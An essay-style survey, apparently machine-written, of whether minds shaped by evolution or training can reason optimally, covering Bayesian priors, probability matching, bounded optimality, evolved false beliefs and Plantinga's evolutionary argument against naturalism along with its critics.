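# Whether a mind shaped by evolution or training can reason optimally

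## What the question asks

Every reasoning agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, perceives, remembers, infers and decides with faculties it did not choose. Natural selection, upbringing and experience shaped the human faculties, and training shapes those of a neural network. Philosophers, psychologists and theorists of artificial agents have long disagreed about whether a mind formed this way can reason as well as possible, and how it could find out.

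An agent can examine its mind only with that same mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes this problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Someone who doubts their own brain and decides to trust a computer program instead has still used their brain to make that decision.

### How starting assumptions fix conclusions

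Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an urn of red and white balls. Nine draws give 3 red and 6 white. The chance that the next ball is red depends on what the observer believed about the urn beforehand. One observer believes that the urn's maker picked a proportion of red at random, with every proportion between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that each draw has that chance of being red. Laplace's rule of succession then adds one to the count of reds and two to the count of draws, which gives 4/11. Another observer believes that the urn began with 10 balls of each colour and that nobody puts the drawn balls back. Seven reds and four whites would remain, which gives 7/11. Both calculate correctly from the same draws, but they start with different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence, and they cannot work out whose prior was right from the nine draws alone.

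A companion piece, Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007), shows how the same evidence can affect observers differently depending on their prior beliefs. The urn holds ten balls, and the first three drawn are red. An observer who knows that it began with five balls of each colour lowers the probability that the next ball is red from 1/2 to 2/7. One who starts from the random proportion raises it from 1/2 to 4/5. A third, who believes that a monkey filled the urn with balls that each had an independent 1/4 chance of being red, keeps it at 1/4 however many reds are drawn.

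An agent can't avoid the problem by making no assumptions. If it treats every possible sequence of colours as equally likely, it will always give the next ball a one-half chance of being red, so it never learns from the draws. An agent does better if it divides its belief equally among the three stories about the urn. After three reds, it will put the chance of another red at about 65 percent, and it will learn more from further draws about which story is true. But this mixture is also a prior, and it fails if the urn was filled in some fourth way.

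### Three questions in one

Whether a mind shaped by evolution or training can reason optimally combines three separate questions: whether it can get beyond the faculties it started with, how much of those faculties it can inspect, and by what standard they count as good or bad.

Whether an agent can get beyond its faculties depends on what counts as getting beyond them. Replying to readers of *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine able to rewrite its own code does not escape its prior, because a full description of how it would respond to every sequence of observations already includes the rewriting. In a more ordinary sense, people routinely get beyond their inborn faculties by using pencils, taking statistics courses and talking with colleagues who disagree. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, raises the possibility that logic and probability theory are products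 of a long public history of argument rather than mechanisms built into each brain. If so, much of human rationality comes from outside those inborn faculties.

Whether an agent can inspect its reasoning is a separate question from whether it reasons well. The observer who is certain of ten red and ten white can write that prior down in full and still have no idea whether the urn matched it. A person can be excellent at catching a ball without being able to describe how they do it. An agent also cannot deliberate about everything, because deciding how long to think takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. In *The roots of rationality*, a survey of how adaptive behaviour comes about, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude that every decision system needs some inflexible core where this regress stops. An agent might study that core at leisure, but it cannot deliberate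 about all of it while using it.

That leaves the standard, where most of the confusion lies.

### What "optimal" leaves open

Calling a way of thinking optimal means that it is the best by a particular objective, in a particular range of environments, among a particular set of alternatives. The word has no definite meaning until all three are specified, and changing any one of them can change whether the same way of thinking is optimal.

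In a game where one of two outcomes comes up at random 70 percent of the time, most people guess that outcome on about 70 percent of the rounds, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Ants, bees, fish and pigeons do it too. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) point out in *To maximize or randomize?* that this has long puzzled economists, because a player who always guesses the likelier outcome does better. That player is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a player who matches (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

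The objective could instead be the growth of a lineage. Each animal in a generation picks action *a* or action *b*. In 70 percent of generations, *a* yields three offspring and *b* yields none; in the rest, *b* yields three and *a* yields none. Conditions are the same for every animal in a generation. Always picking *a* averages 2.1 offspring, against 1.74 for matching, which means picking *a* with a 70 percent chance. But a lineage in which every animal picks *a* dies out in the first bad generation. If each member picks *a* with chance *f*, the lineage multiplies by about 3*f* in a good generation and 3(1 − *f*) in a bad one. Its long-run growth therefore rises and falls with 0.7 log *f* + 0.3 log(1 − *f*), which peaks at *f* = 0.7, so matching is the best strategy for this objective.

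Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a version with nests. On sunny days, which are three in every four, only nests in the valley survive, and on rainy days only those on the plateau do. The simulation began with five lineages of ten animals each. By generation 13, the lineage that always nested in the valley had 15,943,230 animals, while the matching lineage, which chose each site as often as the weather favored it, had 31,149. Rain wiped out the valley lineage in generation 14. By generation 25, the matching lineage had about 174 million animals.

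The environment and the available alternatives matter as much as the objective. Brennan and Lo show that if the weather varied independently for each animal, always choosing the valley would make a lineage grow fastest, because a large lineage would never lose all its members at once. The animals in their model choose with a fixed probability and have no information about the weather. If an animal could predict the weather from the clouds, matching would no longer be the best available strategy, provided the skill added more offspring than its upkeep took away.

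Lo and colleagues looked for traces of this history in 82 volunteers, who each made 200 guesses about which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. In some versions a correct guess paid two virtual dollars and a wrong one nothing; in others a wrong guess still paid one. In both, players would earn the most on average by always naming the likelier star. On the evolutionary model, only the all-or-nothing payoff favours randomising, and people did randomise more when they faced it. Laziness is a poor explanation, since the gain from being right was twice as large there. But the experiment cannot show that ancestral weather is the cause. Players who thought they had found a pattern, when there was none, also randomised more, as did those who had taken courses in probability, and the researchers suspect that some were trying to beat the game.

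The statistician Leonard Savage, in a 1967 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the bettor should compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Perfect rationality requires this because it puts no limit on computation. Bounded optimality instead compares an agent only with other programs that its own machine could run.

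Past a certain point, widening the range of environments makes the standard empty rather than more demanding. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Bhui and colleagues place among their basic principles of rationality, show that no algorithm is best everywhere, because for any assumption it relies on, some environment makes that assumption misleading. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a harsher result about AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power that starts with some belief in every computable environment. For an arbitrary computable rule of conduct, they built a prior that favours a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the rule but gives it no further reward once it deviates. If this world gets a hundred times the weight of everything else together, deviating is worth at most about 0.0099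 on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. The agent therefore keeps to the rule as long as its expected reward for doing so, under the rest of its prior, is more than 0.01. Because it never deviates, it never gathers the evidence that would count against the punishing world.

Leike and Hutter also considered Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

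The opposite danger is to pick the objective after seeing the behaviour. Almost any behaviour then comes out optimal, a worry that Bhui and colleagues acknowledge about their own field. The remedy is to measure the candidate objectives separately, as Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) did in *Honeybee economics*. Biologists had disputed whether foraging bees maximise the rate at which they take in energy or the energy they gain per unit spent. With unlimited sugar water, bees in the shade kept spending energy on body heat, which let them drink faster, even as the air warmed. When the experimenters restricted the flow, the bees saved energy by producing less heat as the air warmed. So the bees pursued both objectives, and the balance depended on the food supply. The experiment did not support an older proposal that bees leave a feeder with a partly filled crop because this improves their efficiency.

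### The processes that shape minds

The priors and habits come from processes that fit behaviour to circumstances, of which Bhui and colleagues list six. Thinking differs from the other five because it mostly uses faculties that they build, but it too adjusts behaviour to the problem at hand.

| Process | How it works | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Within a single decision, an agent attends, remembers and weighs its options | The agent misjudges what causes what, or how able it is |
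| Learning | Outcomes of past decisions alter later ones | An early bad experience puts the agent off an option that would have paid |
| Development | Over years, body and mind grow to suit the conditions that early cues point to | Conditions change after the sensitive period; children from hostile homes stay alert to threat long after they move |
| Market selection | Money flows towards people and firms whose decisions pay | Traders profit by copying a mistaken crowd, and prices drift further from value |
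| Cultural evolution | People copy skills, norms and tools, often without knowing why they work | People follow others and ignore what they know themselves |
| Genetic evolution | Heritable traits that raise reproduction spread over generations | The environment changes and old traits no longer fit it |

The slower processes give the faster ones their starting points. On this account, a population's genes act like a prior about the environment its members will probably meet, and learning starts from that prior. A fast process often cannot track the slow process's objective directly, so it tracks a proxy, which can diverge from the objective. Bhui and colleagues call this proxy failure. For example, the brain's dopamine system reinforces immediate rewards, which mostly served survival and reproduction, but it will also reinforce an addiction.

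Training shapes a neural network much as these processes shape an animal. A network is a large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. During training, a program feeds in an example, scores the output, works out which small changes to the numbers would have improved the score, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nobody writes in the rules of reasoning. Chater observes that these models' abilities emerge as a by-product of training on vast amounts of text. Natural selection sorts among many varying individuals, while training typically adjusts a single set of numbers, but both keep whatever scores well, which may or may not be good reasoning.

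### Three senses of "rational"

Chater describes rationality as one of the most central and least well defined concepts in cognitive science. Part of the problem is that disciplines use the word differently. Bhui and colleagues, following the biologist Alex Kacelnik, distinguish three uses. Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean reaching a belief or decision by appropriate reasoning. Economists mean consistent choice. If an agent's choices obey certain axioms (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), an observer can describe the agent as choosing the highest option on a stable ranking, however it actually made the choices. Biologists mean fitness (expected reproductive success).

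An agent can have one of these without the others. The matching animals in the nest simulation are as fit as blind choosers in their world can be, yet they do not reason, and their random choices do not fit the economists' picture of an agent that always takes the option it ranks highest. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss work by Kacelnik and two colleagues on real animals that sometimes try a poorer food source to check whether conditions have changed. This habit serves them well, though it makes their choices look inconsistent by the economists' axioms. Fitness does not guarantee true beliefs either, since a creature may benefit from a misperception. An argument that selection made minds fit therefore needs another step to show that they reason well, and much of the dispute among the five main positions is about how large that step is.

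Some philosophers and scientists hold that an evolutionary origin is a reason to trust a mind, because creatures whose beliefs were badly wrong tended to die before they reproduced. Others argue that selection favours behaviour, not true beliefs, so a mind that learns where it came from should lose confidence in its conclusions. Many cognitive scientists and computer scientists prefer a different standard, which is whether a mind makes the best use of its limited time, memory and energy. Their critics still judge reasoning by logic, probability theory and expected value, and infer from people's persistent errors that human minds fall well short. A fifth view is that a mind can begin with flawed faculties, use them to find some of their flaws, and improve.

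## The case for trusting reasoning that evolution produced

Yudkowsky uses an urn example to show that an observer cannot choose a prior from evidence alone. People who trust evolved minds answer that natural selection has already eliminated many bad priors, because creatures that had them left few descendants.

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave this argument its best-known form in *Natural Kinds* (1969), where he observed that every reasonable expectation depends on resemblance. A child who burns a hand on one stove avoids the next because the two look alike. But any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so a learner needs some inborn sense of which resemblances matter. This sense might not match the regularities in nature, but natural selection explains why it mostly does. Quine wrote that creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong (their inferences from cases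 they have met to cases they have not) have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind."

Quine credited natural selection only with a sense of similarity good enough for "primitive inductions", and added that people revise it as they mature and again when they do science. For example, a whale looks more like a shark than like a bat, but biologists group whales with bats as mammals.

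The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that people are easy to predict because evolution designed them to be rational. In *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described the method everyone uses to make such predictions. An observer works out what a creature ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone who overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Dennett doubted that anyone could count beliefs, but guessed that over nine-tenths of a person's beliefs would turn out to be relevant truths that experience had made available.

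*Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?* (Polonioli, 2015) cites Simpson's remark that a monkey with no realistic perception of the branch it jumped for soon died and so was not one of our ancestors. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous."

### Two premises

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that the case for trusting evolved reasoning needs two premises: that evolution produces nearly optimal systems, and that an optimal cognitive system is a rational one. He rejected both. "Optimal" here can only mean best for fitness, which need not be the same as reasoning well.

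Critics of the claim that evolution yields nearly optimal systems point out that evolution has causes besides selection. Genes also spread or disappear by chance, a process called drift, which can eliminate a useful variant, especially in a small population. And selection can act only on the variants that arise. Polonioli repeats Stich's example of albinism in arctic animals. A white coat helps them, but the genes that produce it also damage their eyesight. White fur with good eyes would be better, but apparently that combination was never available. Similarly, many species of the centipede *Scolopendra* have 21 body segments and many others have 23, but nobody has ever found an individual with 22.

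Dennett came to accept much of this. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) note that the human retina is inside out and that selection cannot reach a better design if every route to it passes through worse ones.

A letter in The New York Review of Books, replying to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, gives the defenders' answer on drift. It argues that drift is astronomically unlikely to produce organs such as eyes, which have many precise parts in exact arrangements, and that the brain shows the same signs of good design. This is a good reason to think that selection built the brain's main faculties, but it does not show that they are close to optimal, since selection also produced the eye, whose retina is the wrong way round. Quine's version can survive this objection because it requires only that minds with very bad inductions die out, not that minds be optimal. The harder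 question for him is whether the inductions that improve fitness are also the ones that lead to truth.

### When mistakes are cheap

Stich gave two reasons why natural selection might not favor the most reliable reasoning. Reliable thinking can be "expensive in terms of time, effort, and cognitive hardware", so selection may favor a less reliable system that needs less of these. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others, so selection may favor a system that makes more mistakes overall but avoids the most harmful ones.

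*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) had already used experiments by the psychologist John Garcia to make the point about costs. It reports that Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage, or food pellets of the same size.

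The flavour had not harmed the rats. Stich suspected that most illness among wild rats also comes from infections that food does not carry. If so, most of the foods their rule makes them avoid are harmless. He had no figures on rat disease, but his argument did not depend on them. The rule could have evolved even if he was right, because a rat loses little by skipping a harmless food and may die from eating a poisonous one.

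The experiments also partly support Quine. A rat that blames its nausea on the taste of a meal rather than on the cage starts with a sensible assumption about what makes animals sick.

Fleeing can be the better choice even when danger is unlikely. For example, an animal that hears a rustle in the grass might lose 100 units of fitness if it fails to flee from a snake, but only 1 unit if it flees when there is no snake. If *p* is the probability that a snake made the noise, the average loss is 100*p* from staying put and 1 − *p* from fleeing. Fleeing is therefore better whenever 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101, just under 1 percent.

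Suppose the animal hears 1,000 rustles and snakes make 20 of them. If it always stays put, it loses 2,000 units. If it always flees, it loses 980, although 98 percent of its flights are needless. An animal that could identify the snakes perfectly would avoid both mistakes, but it would save only 0.98 units per rustle compared with always fleeing. If the sharper senses and extra thought use up more than that, the animal that always flees will leave more descendants. Similarly, the philosophers Roche and Sober show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none.

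### Caution without false belief

The fleeing animal in the snake example need not believe anything false. It can put the chance of a snake at exactly 2 percent and run anyway, because running is the better bet. McKay and Dennett make the same point about people who look before crossing a road that they are almost sure is clear. They believe that a car *might* be coming, and the absence of a car does not make that belief false. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, either mistake would kill them, so they might well bet that the road was clear.

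This answer shows that cautious behaviour need not come from false beliefs, but it does not show that cautious animals have accurate ones. In the snake example, fleeing shows only that the animal's estimate of *p* is above 1/101. An accurate animal will flee, but so will a nervous one that puts the chance at 60 percent. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing how harmful each mistake is. If both mistakes are equally harmful, fleeing is worthwhile only when *p* is above one half, so the accurate animal will stay and the nervous one will still flee.

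The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed error management theory, which predicts that where one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors' reproductive success more than another, selection produced a bias towards the less harmful one. In one of their examples, men who had talked briefly with women rated the women's sexual interest higher than the women themselves did. Haselton and Buss suggest that a missed chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than a wasted courtship.

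McKay and Dennett reply that such biases may be cautious rules for action rather than beliefs. This is more convincing for avoiding possible snakes than for men's ratings of women's interest. A man can rate a woman's interest without courting her, so a high rating looks more like a sincere overestimate. However, the gap between the men's ratings and the women's own reports would also appear if the women understated their interest.

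### Which false beliefs are useful

McKay and Dennett then looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured. They excluded false beliefs that help only by luck. In Stich's example, a man catches a plane that crashes, but would have missed it if he had been wrong about the departure time. They also excluded breakdowns, such as dementia patients mistaking their own reflections for strangers. A case qualifies only if it involves a real belief, such beliefs regularly helped our ancestors, and the belief itself was useful rather than just a side effect of a useful mechanism.

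| Apparent case | Why it might help | McKay and Dennett's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating threats | Missing a threat costs more than a false alarm | May be a cautious rule for action, with no false belief |
| Trembling on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon | Fear of heights prevents falls | An automatic reaction that conflicts with what the person believes; probably not useful in itself |
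| A paralysed man's delusion that the partner who left him is still faithful | It protects him from despair | Comfort is not the same as fitness, and his head injuries may explain the delusion |
| Belief in gods who punish cheats | It restrains people who might get caught | No strong evidence that the belief itself changes behaviour |
| Believing one's own lies | A sincere liar gives fewer signs of lying | No direct evidence; in one experiment, self-deceivers seemed, if anything, less trustworthy to others |
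| Recovery after a sham treatment | The body spends more on healing when help seems near | A side effect of responding to signs of help that were usually true |
| Overconfidence about succeeding | People try more often, and failure is cheap | Mostly a side effect, like a smoke detector's false alarms |
| Rosy views of one's partner, one's children or one's own illness | They sustain care for a family or protect health | Accepted as the best candidates |

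The evidence for the cases McKay and Dennett accept is uneven. In one group of studies, 95 percent of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86 percent of parents said their child had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help couples stay together and parents keep caring for their children.

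Their health example is a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had received an AIDS diagnosis about a year earlier. Two-thirds died before the study ended. Those who most fully accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who accepted it least. The link held after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. But some men may have sensed a decline that these measures missed, and accepted death because they were closer to it. Longer survival with AIDS also does not show that optimism gave our ancestors more descendants, an objection McKay and Dennett also raise against comforting delusions.

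Other researchers disagreed with McKay and Dennett from both sides. Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions qualify as useful false beliefs. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also found the case for positive illusions weak, but argued that successful belief systems rely heavily on other kinds of false belief. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) tried to take a position between those who saw no convincing evidence of useful false beliefs and those who thought them obviously widespread.

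On McKay and Dennett's account, these illusions would be just as useful if they were true. A parent who believes their child is gifted benefits equally whether or not the child is. Selection would therefore favour a tendency to believe certain things whatever the evidence, especially where experience is unlikely to contradict them. If so, people have less reason to trust their judgement of themselves and those they love than their judgement of whether a branch will hold their weight.

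### How far the trust extends

Stich also objected that even a way of reasoning that usually delivers the truth in the conditions where it evolved can fail elsewhere. One species of toad learns after a single attempt not to eat a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing metal pellets that roll past until it is full. People make similar mistakes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that people expect causes to resemble their effects, so they expect great events to have great causes. Stich accepted that this habit may have served hunter-gatherers well, but thought it clearly unsuitable for working out what causes cancer.

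The selection argument is also not a reason to dismiss the laboratory evidence of human error. Polonioli points out that the argument is about whether beliefs match the world, while most of the experiments test whether people follow the rules of logic, probability and decision theory. An animal could have mostly true beliefs and still break those rules.

Even after these objections, we can presume that people reason reliably about matters where mistakes regularly deprived their ancestors of food, safety or offspring. McKay and Dennett allow for exceptions but still think the exchange rate between survival and truth is "likely to be fair in most circumstances." Some critics reject even this presumption. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that an evolutionary origin gives a mind reason to distrust itself, and researchers have used simulations and theorems to ask whether useful perceptions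 must be accurate.

The presumption covers much less than Dennett's guess about the share of true beliefs might suggest. He illustrated the guess with the Greek philosopher Democritus, supposing for the sake of argument that Democritus's whole theory of physics was false. Democritus would still have known where his home was, how to tell good sandals from bad ones, and millions of passing facts about his surroundings, so nearly all his beliefs could have been true. Our ancestors' survival did not depend on their views about atoms, free will or infinite sets, so selection gives little reason to expect sound instincts on such questions. Confidence in physics or mathematics has to come mainly from experiments, proofs and other people's criticism, although reading a dial or checking a line of a proof still relies on our evolved faculties.

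## The case that an evolved mind should distrust itself

Reading a dial or checking a proof gives us knowledge only if the faculties we use are reliable. Plantinga argues that people who think those faculties evolved without guidance cannot rationally believe the faculties are reliable. He takes the worry from Charles Darwin, who wrote in an 1881 letter of a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind developed from those of lower animals were trustworthy at all. Plantinga acknowledges that Darwin probably meant religious and philosophical convictions, but he extends the doubt to every belief.

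### The argument step by step

Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, works with three claims. R is the claim that our faculties are reliable, meaning roughly that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. N is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. E is the claim that our faculties arose through the processes that current evolutionary theory describes. The argument then runs:

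1. The probability of R, given N and E, is either low or inscrutable, which means that nobody can estimate it.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a defeater for R.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief their faculties produce, including their belief in N and E.
4. Nothing can remove this defeater, because any argument for R would rely on the faculties in doubt.
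5. So nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both N and E.

A defeater is a consideration that takes away someone's justification for a belief. In Plantinga's example, you believe that a woman swims well because she is a lifeguard. Your defeater is learning that she is Frisian and that 45 percent of Frisian lifeguards swim poorly. If you then find out that she graduated from a lifeguarding school that requires excellent swimming, you can return to your first belief. Plantinga thinks that a naturalist who loses the justification for trusting their own mind cannot regain it in this way.

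Plantinga concludes that nobody can rationally believe both naturalism and evolution, though both might still be true. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, compares the pair to the sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which can easily be true although nobody could sensibly believe it. Plantinga himself recommends keeping evolution and replacing naturalism with belief in God.

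### How useful behaviour could come with false beliefs

Natural selection acts on what creatures do, so a belief can affect selection only through behaviour. The philosopher Patricia Churchland, whom Plantinga quotes, wrote that a nervous system's main job is to get the body where it needs to be, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost."

Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures much like ourselves on another planet. We know only that they have beliefs and that they evolved without guidance. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behaviour, or might affect it, but not because of what the beliefs are about. A heavy book can hold a door open whatever its pages say, and a belief, if it is a structure in the brain, might likewise move muscles through its electrical and chemical properties. Philosophers call this view semantic epiphenomenalism, and Plantinga thinks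 it very likely if people are purely material, as most naturalists believe. The content of the creatures' beliefs might also guide their actions but harm them, a case he sets aside as very unlikely. Finally, the content might guide their actions and help them survive.

Plantinga puts the chance that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour at 0.7, and the chance of reliable faculties in that case at 0.2. If content does guide behaviour usefully, he puts the chance of reliable faculties at 0.9. The overall probability of reliable faculties is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.41. Plantinga calls an exact calculation laughable and says that other estimates would give much the same result. But in a note he considers someone who gives content an even chance of mattering, which raises the probability to 0.55. He had defined a low probability as one below 0.5, so a modest change in one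 estimate overturns the result.

Even where beliefs guide action, Plantinga thinks false ones could serve as well as true ones, because behaviour also depends on desires. His example is Paul, a prehistoric man who runs from a tiger. Paul might want to be eaten but think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to find a better one. Or he might want to pet the tiger, thinking it a friendly cat, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away. A whole set of beliefs could also be systematically false. If Paul thinks that everything around him is a witch, his belief "that witch is a tiger" is false, but it makes him run just as fast.

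An opponent might say that the content of a belief is a pattern in the brain, so content does cause behaviour. Plantinga answers that the pattern would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false. He is right about the movement, but the truth of the belief can affect whether the movement succeeds. A frog in a given brain state will flick out its tongue whether or not a fly is there, but it will eat only if there is one. William Ramsey made a similar point in *Naturalism Defeated?*, a 2002 collection of essays on the argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ramsey held that creatures find food and avoid predators because their beliefs work like accurate maps. Plantinga replied that naturalists still have to explain how the content of a belief can cause anything.

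### A thousand coin tosses

In *Evolution vs. Naturalism* (2008), Plantinga says that if the truth of a creature's beliefs makes no difference to its survival, each belief is about as likely to be false as true. By his figures, a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs would then have a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁸ that at least three-quarters of them are true.

The arithmetic is correct. The probability is the same as that of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹. For 100 beliefs, Plantinga gives a probability of about one in a million, but the correct figure is about 0.3 in a million.

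But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. Beliefs that come from the same eyes or the same memory tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a creature's senses are equally likely to be 90 percent reliable or 10 percent reliable. Each belief still has a one-half chance of being true, but the chance that at least 750 of its 1,000 beliefs are true is now also about one half.

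The one-half figure for each belief is also doubtful. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, argues that it assumes what Plantinga set out to prove. Suppose a predator is present half the time, and the chance is still one half when a creature believes there is one. Then the creature must be just as likely to form this belief when there is no predator as when there is one, so its predator detection is useless. Plantinga could reply that one half only expresses our ignorance about the creature. But if we don't know how good its senses are, we should consider both good and bad senses, as in the 90-or-10 example, and the resulting probability is no longer tiny.

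Marques Segundo also objects that Plantinga leaves out variation, which selection requires. A biologist would compare creatures that are right 90 percent of the time with others that are right half the time or less, and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accuracy for each kind. Plantinga makes no such comparison, so his low probability is unsupported. Selection still might not favor the accurate creatures, since the drawbacks of sharper senses can outweigh the benefits.

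### Can belief and behaviour come apart?

Plantinga's low estimate also requires that a brain state could have almost any content, whatever behaviour it produces. Law, in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, denies this. He imagines a man who badly wants water and has a brain state that makes him walk five miles south. That state is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than that there is water five miles north. If the water is to the south, the man lives and his belief was probably true, whereas a brain state that sent him north would probably have been a false belief and would have led to his death. Selection would therefore favour true beliefs even if content itself caused nothing.

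Law says that many people find this link between content and behaviour obvious and that Plantinga has not ruled it out, but he does not claim to have proved it. His example also holds the man's desire fixed, whereas Plantinga's stories about Paul change desires and beliefs together. A man who hated water and thought it lay to the north would also walk south, but he would refuse to drink when he reached the water. An odd combination of beliefs and desires can lead to sensible behaviour in one situation but will usually lead to disaster in another.

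Draper (2007) makes a related point in *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*. If there were an alligator in his bathtub, he might survive by believing that the tub contained a dangerous mermaid, but most of the false beliefs he could have, such as that the tub was empty or that the alligator was gentle, would get him hurt. In the case of Paul's witches, someone who believes "this witch is a dangerous alligator" also believes that the thing is dangerous, that it is an animal and that it is an alligator, so most of what such a person believes would be true.

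Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, add that selection can act only on variants that arise, and minds full of useful false beliefs may never have arisen. Such minds are easy to imagine, but Plantinga gives no reason to think that any existed among our ancestors.

They also find a gap in the reasoning that Plantinga bases on Churchland's remark. Suppose that once we know a set of beliefs produces useful behaviour, learning that the beliefs are true does not make them any more likely to evolve. It doesn't follow that true beliefs are no likelier to evolve than false ones, because true beliefs may be likelier to produce useful behaviour. Similarly, a low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, even though it adds no evidence once we know a storm is coming.

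Beliefs and behaviour could also be connected without beliefs causing behaviour. In some human populations, one gene produces both resistance to malaria and anaemia, and a brain event might likewise produce both a belief and an action. So for everyday beliefs about food, places and predators, Plantinga has not shown that the probability of reliable faculties is low. Draper thinks the overall probability is inscrutable, because nobody could have predicted whether unguided evolution would produce creatures whose beliefs guide their behaviour. Plantinga regards inscrutability as enough for his argument.

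### From a low probability to a defeater

Merricks (2002) argues in *Conditional Probability and Defeat* that even if the probability is low, this alone does not give a naturalist a defeater. Any particular hand of five cards has a chance of about one in 2.6 million, but a player who looks at their cards has no reason to doubt what they are. The same holds for inscrutable probabilities. Fitelson and Sober note that few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and this is no reason to doubt special relativity.

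Plantinga accepts that a low or inscrutable probability is not always reason enough to give up a belief, but argues by analogy that it is in this case. Someone who believes that an evil demon made them and gives its creatures mostly false beliefs has reason to give up the belief that their faculties are reliable. Plantinga also compares the naturalist to someone who has reason to distrust a thermometer because it comes from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes some of the instruments unreliable. Merricks replies that the demon's creatures really are unreliable, while the naturalist learns only that unreliability was likely. He thinks a better comparison is a telephone that has worked for years. If its owner learns that almost all phones from that manufacturer are bad, the sensible conclusion is that this one is a lucky exception. Draper similarly objects that someone who already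 had good reason to trust the thermometer does not lose that reason by learning about the factory.

The telephone comparison has a weakness, however. The owner knows that the phone works because they have checked it with their ears and memory, but nobody has a second set of faculties for checking the first. Cross describes a later example of Plantinga's that uses this fact. Suppose you believe you have taken a pill that makes the vast majority of people who take it unreliable about everything. You can't reassure yourself by recalling how well your mind has been working, because the pill may have affected your memory too.

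This is Plantinga's best analogy, because the pill, like unguided evolution in his argument, makes unreliability only probable. But someone who worries about the pill believes that most people who took it became unreliable thinkers. Nobody has found that most species that evolved without guidance and can form beliefs have mostly false ones. The low probability that evolved minds are reliable comes from rough guesses such as the 0.7 above, which are much weaker grounds for distrusting everything.

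According to the review of *Naturalism Defeated?*, Plantinga answered Merricks by arguing that the belief that our faculties are reliable (R) has warrant only if the part of the mind that produces it has the purpose of producing true beliefs. Undirected evolution, he said, would instead give our faculties the purpose of raising fitness. This reply assumes that the two purposes conflict, but selection could have favoured accurate eyesight because it raised fitness.

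### An error and a defence

Fitelson and Sober also criticised Plantinga's separate "preliminary argument" that N and E are probably false, given that R is true. Plantinga treated the probability of R as close to 1 because we all believe it. He also treated naturalism and traditional theism as the only significant alternatives, with comparable probabilities, and held that R was unlikely on naturalism. These claims conflict if "comparable" means roughly equal. For example, if each view has a probability of 0.5, and R has a probability of 1 on theism and 0.2 on naturalism, then the overall probability of R is only 0.6.

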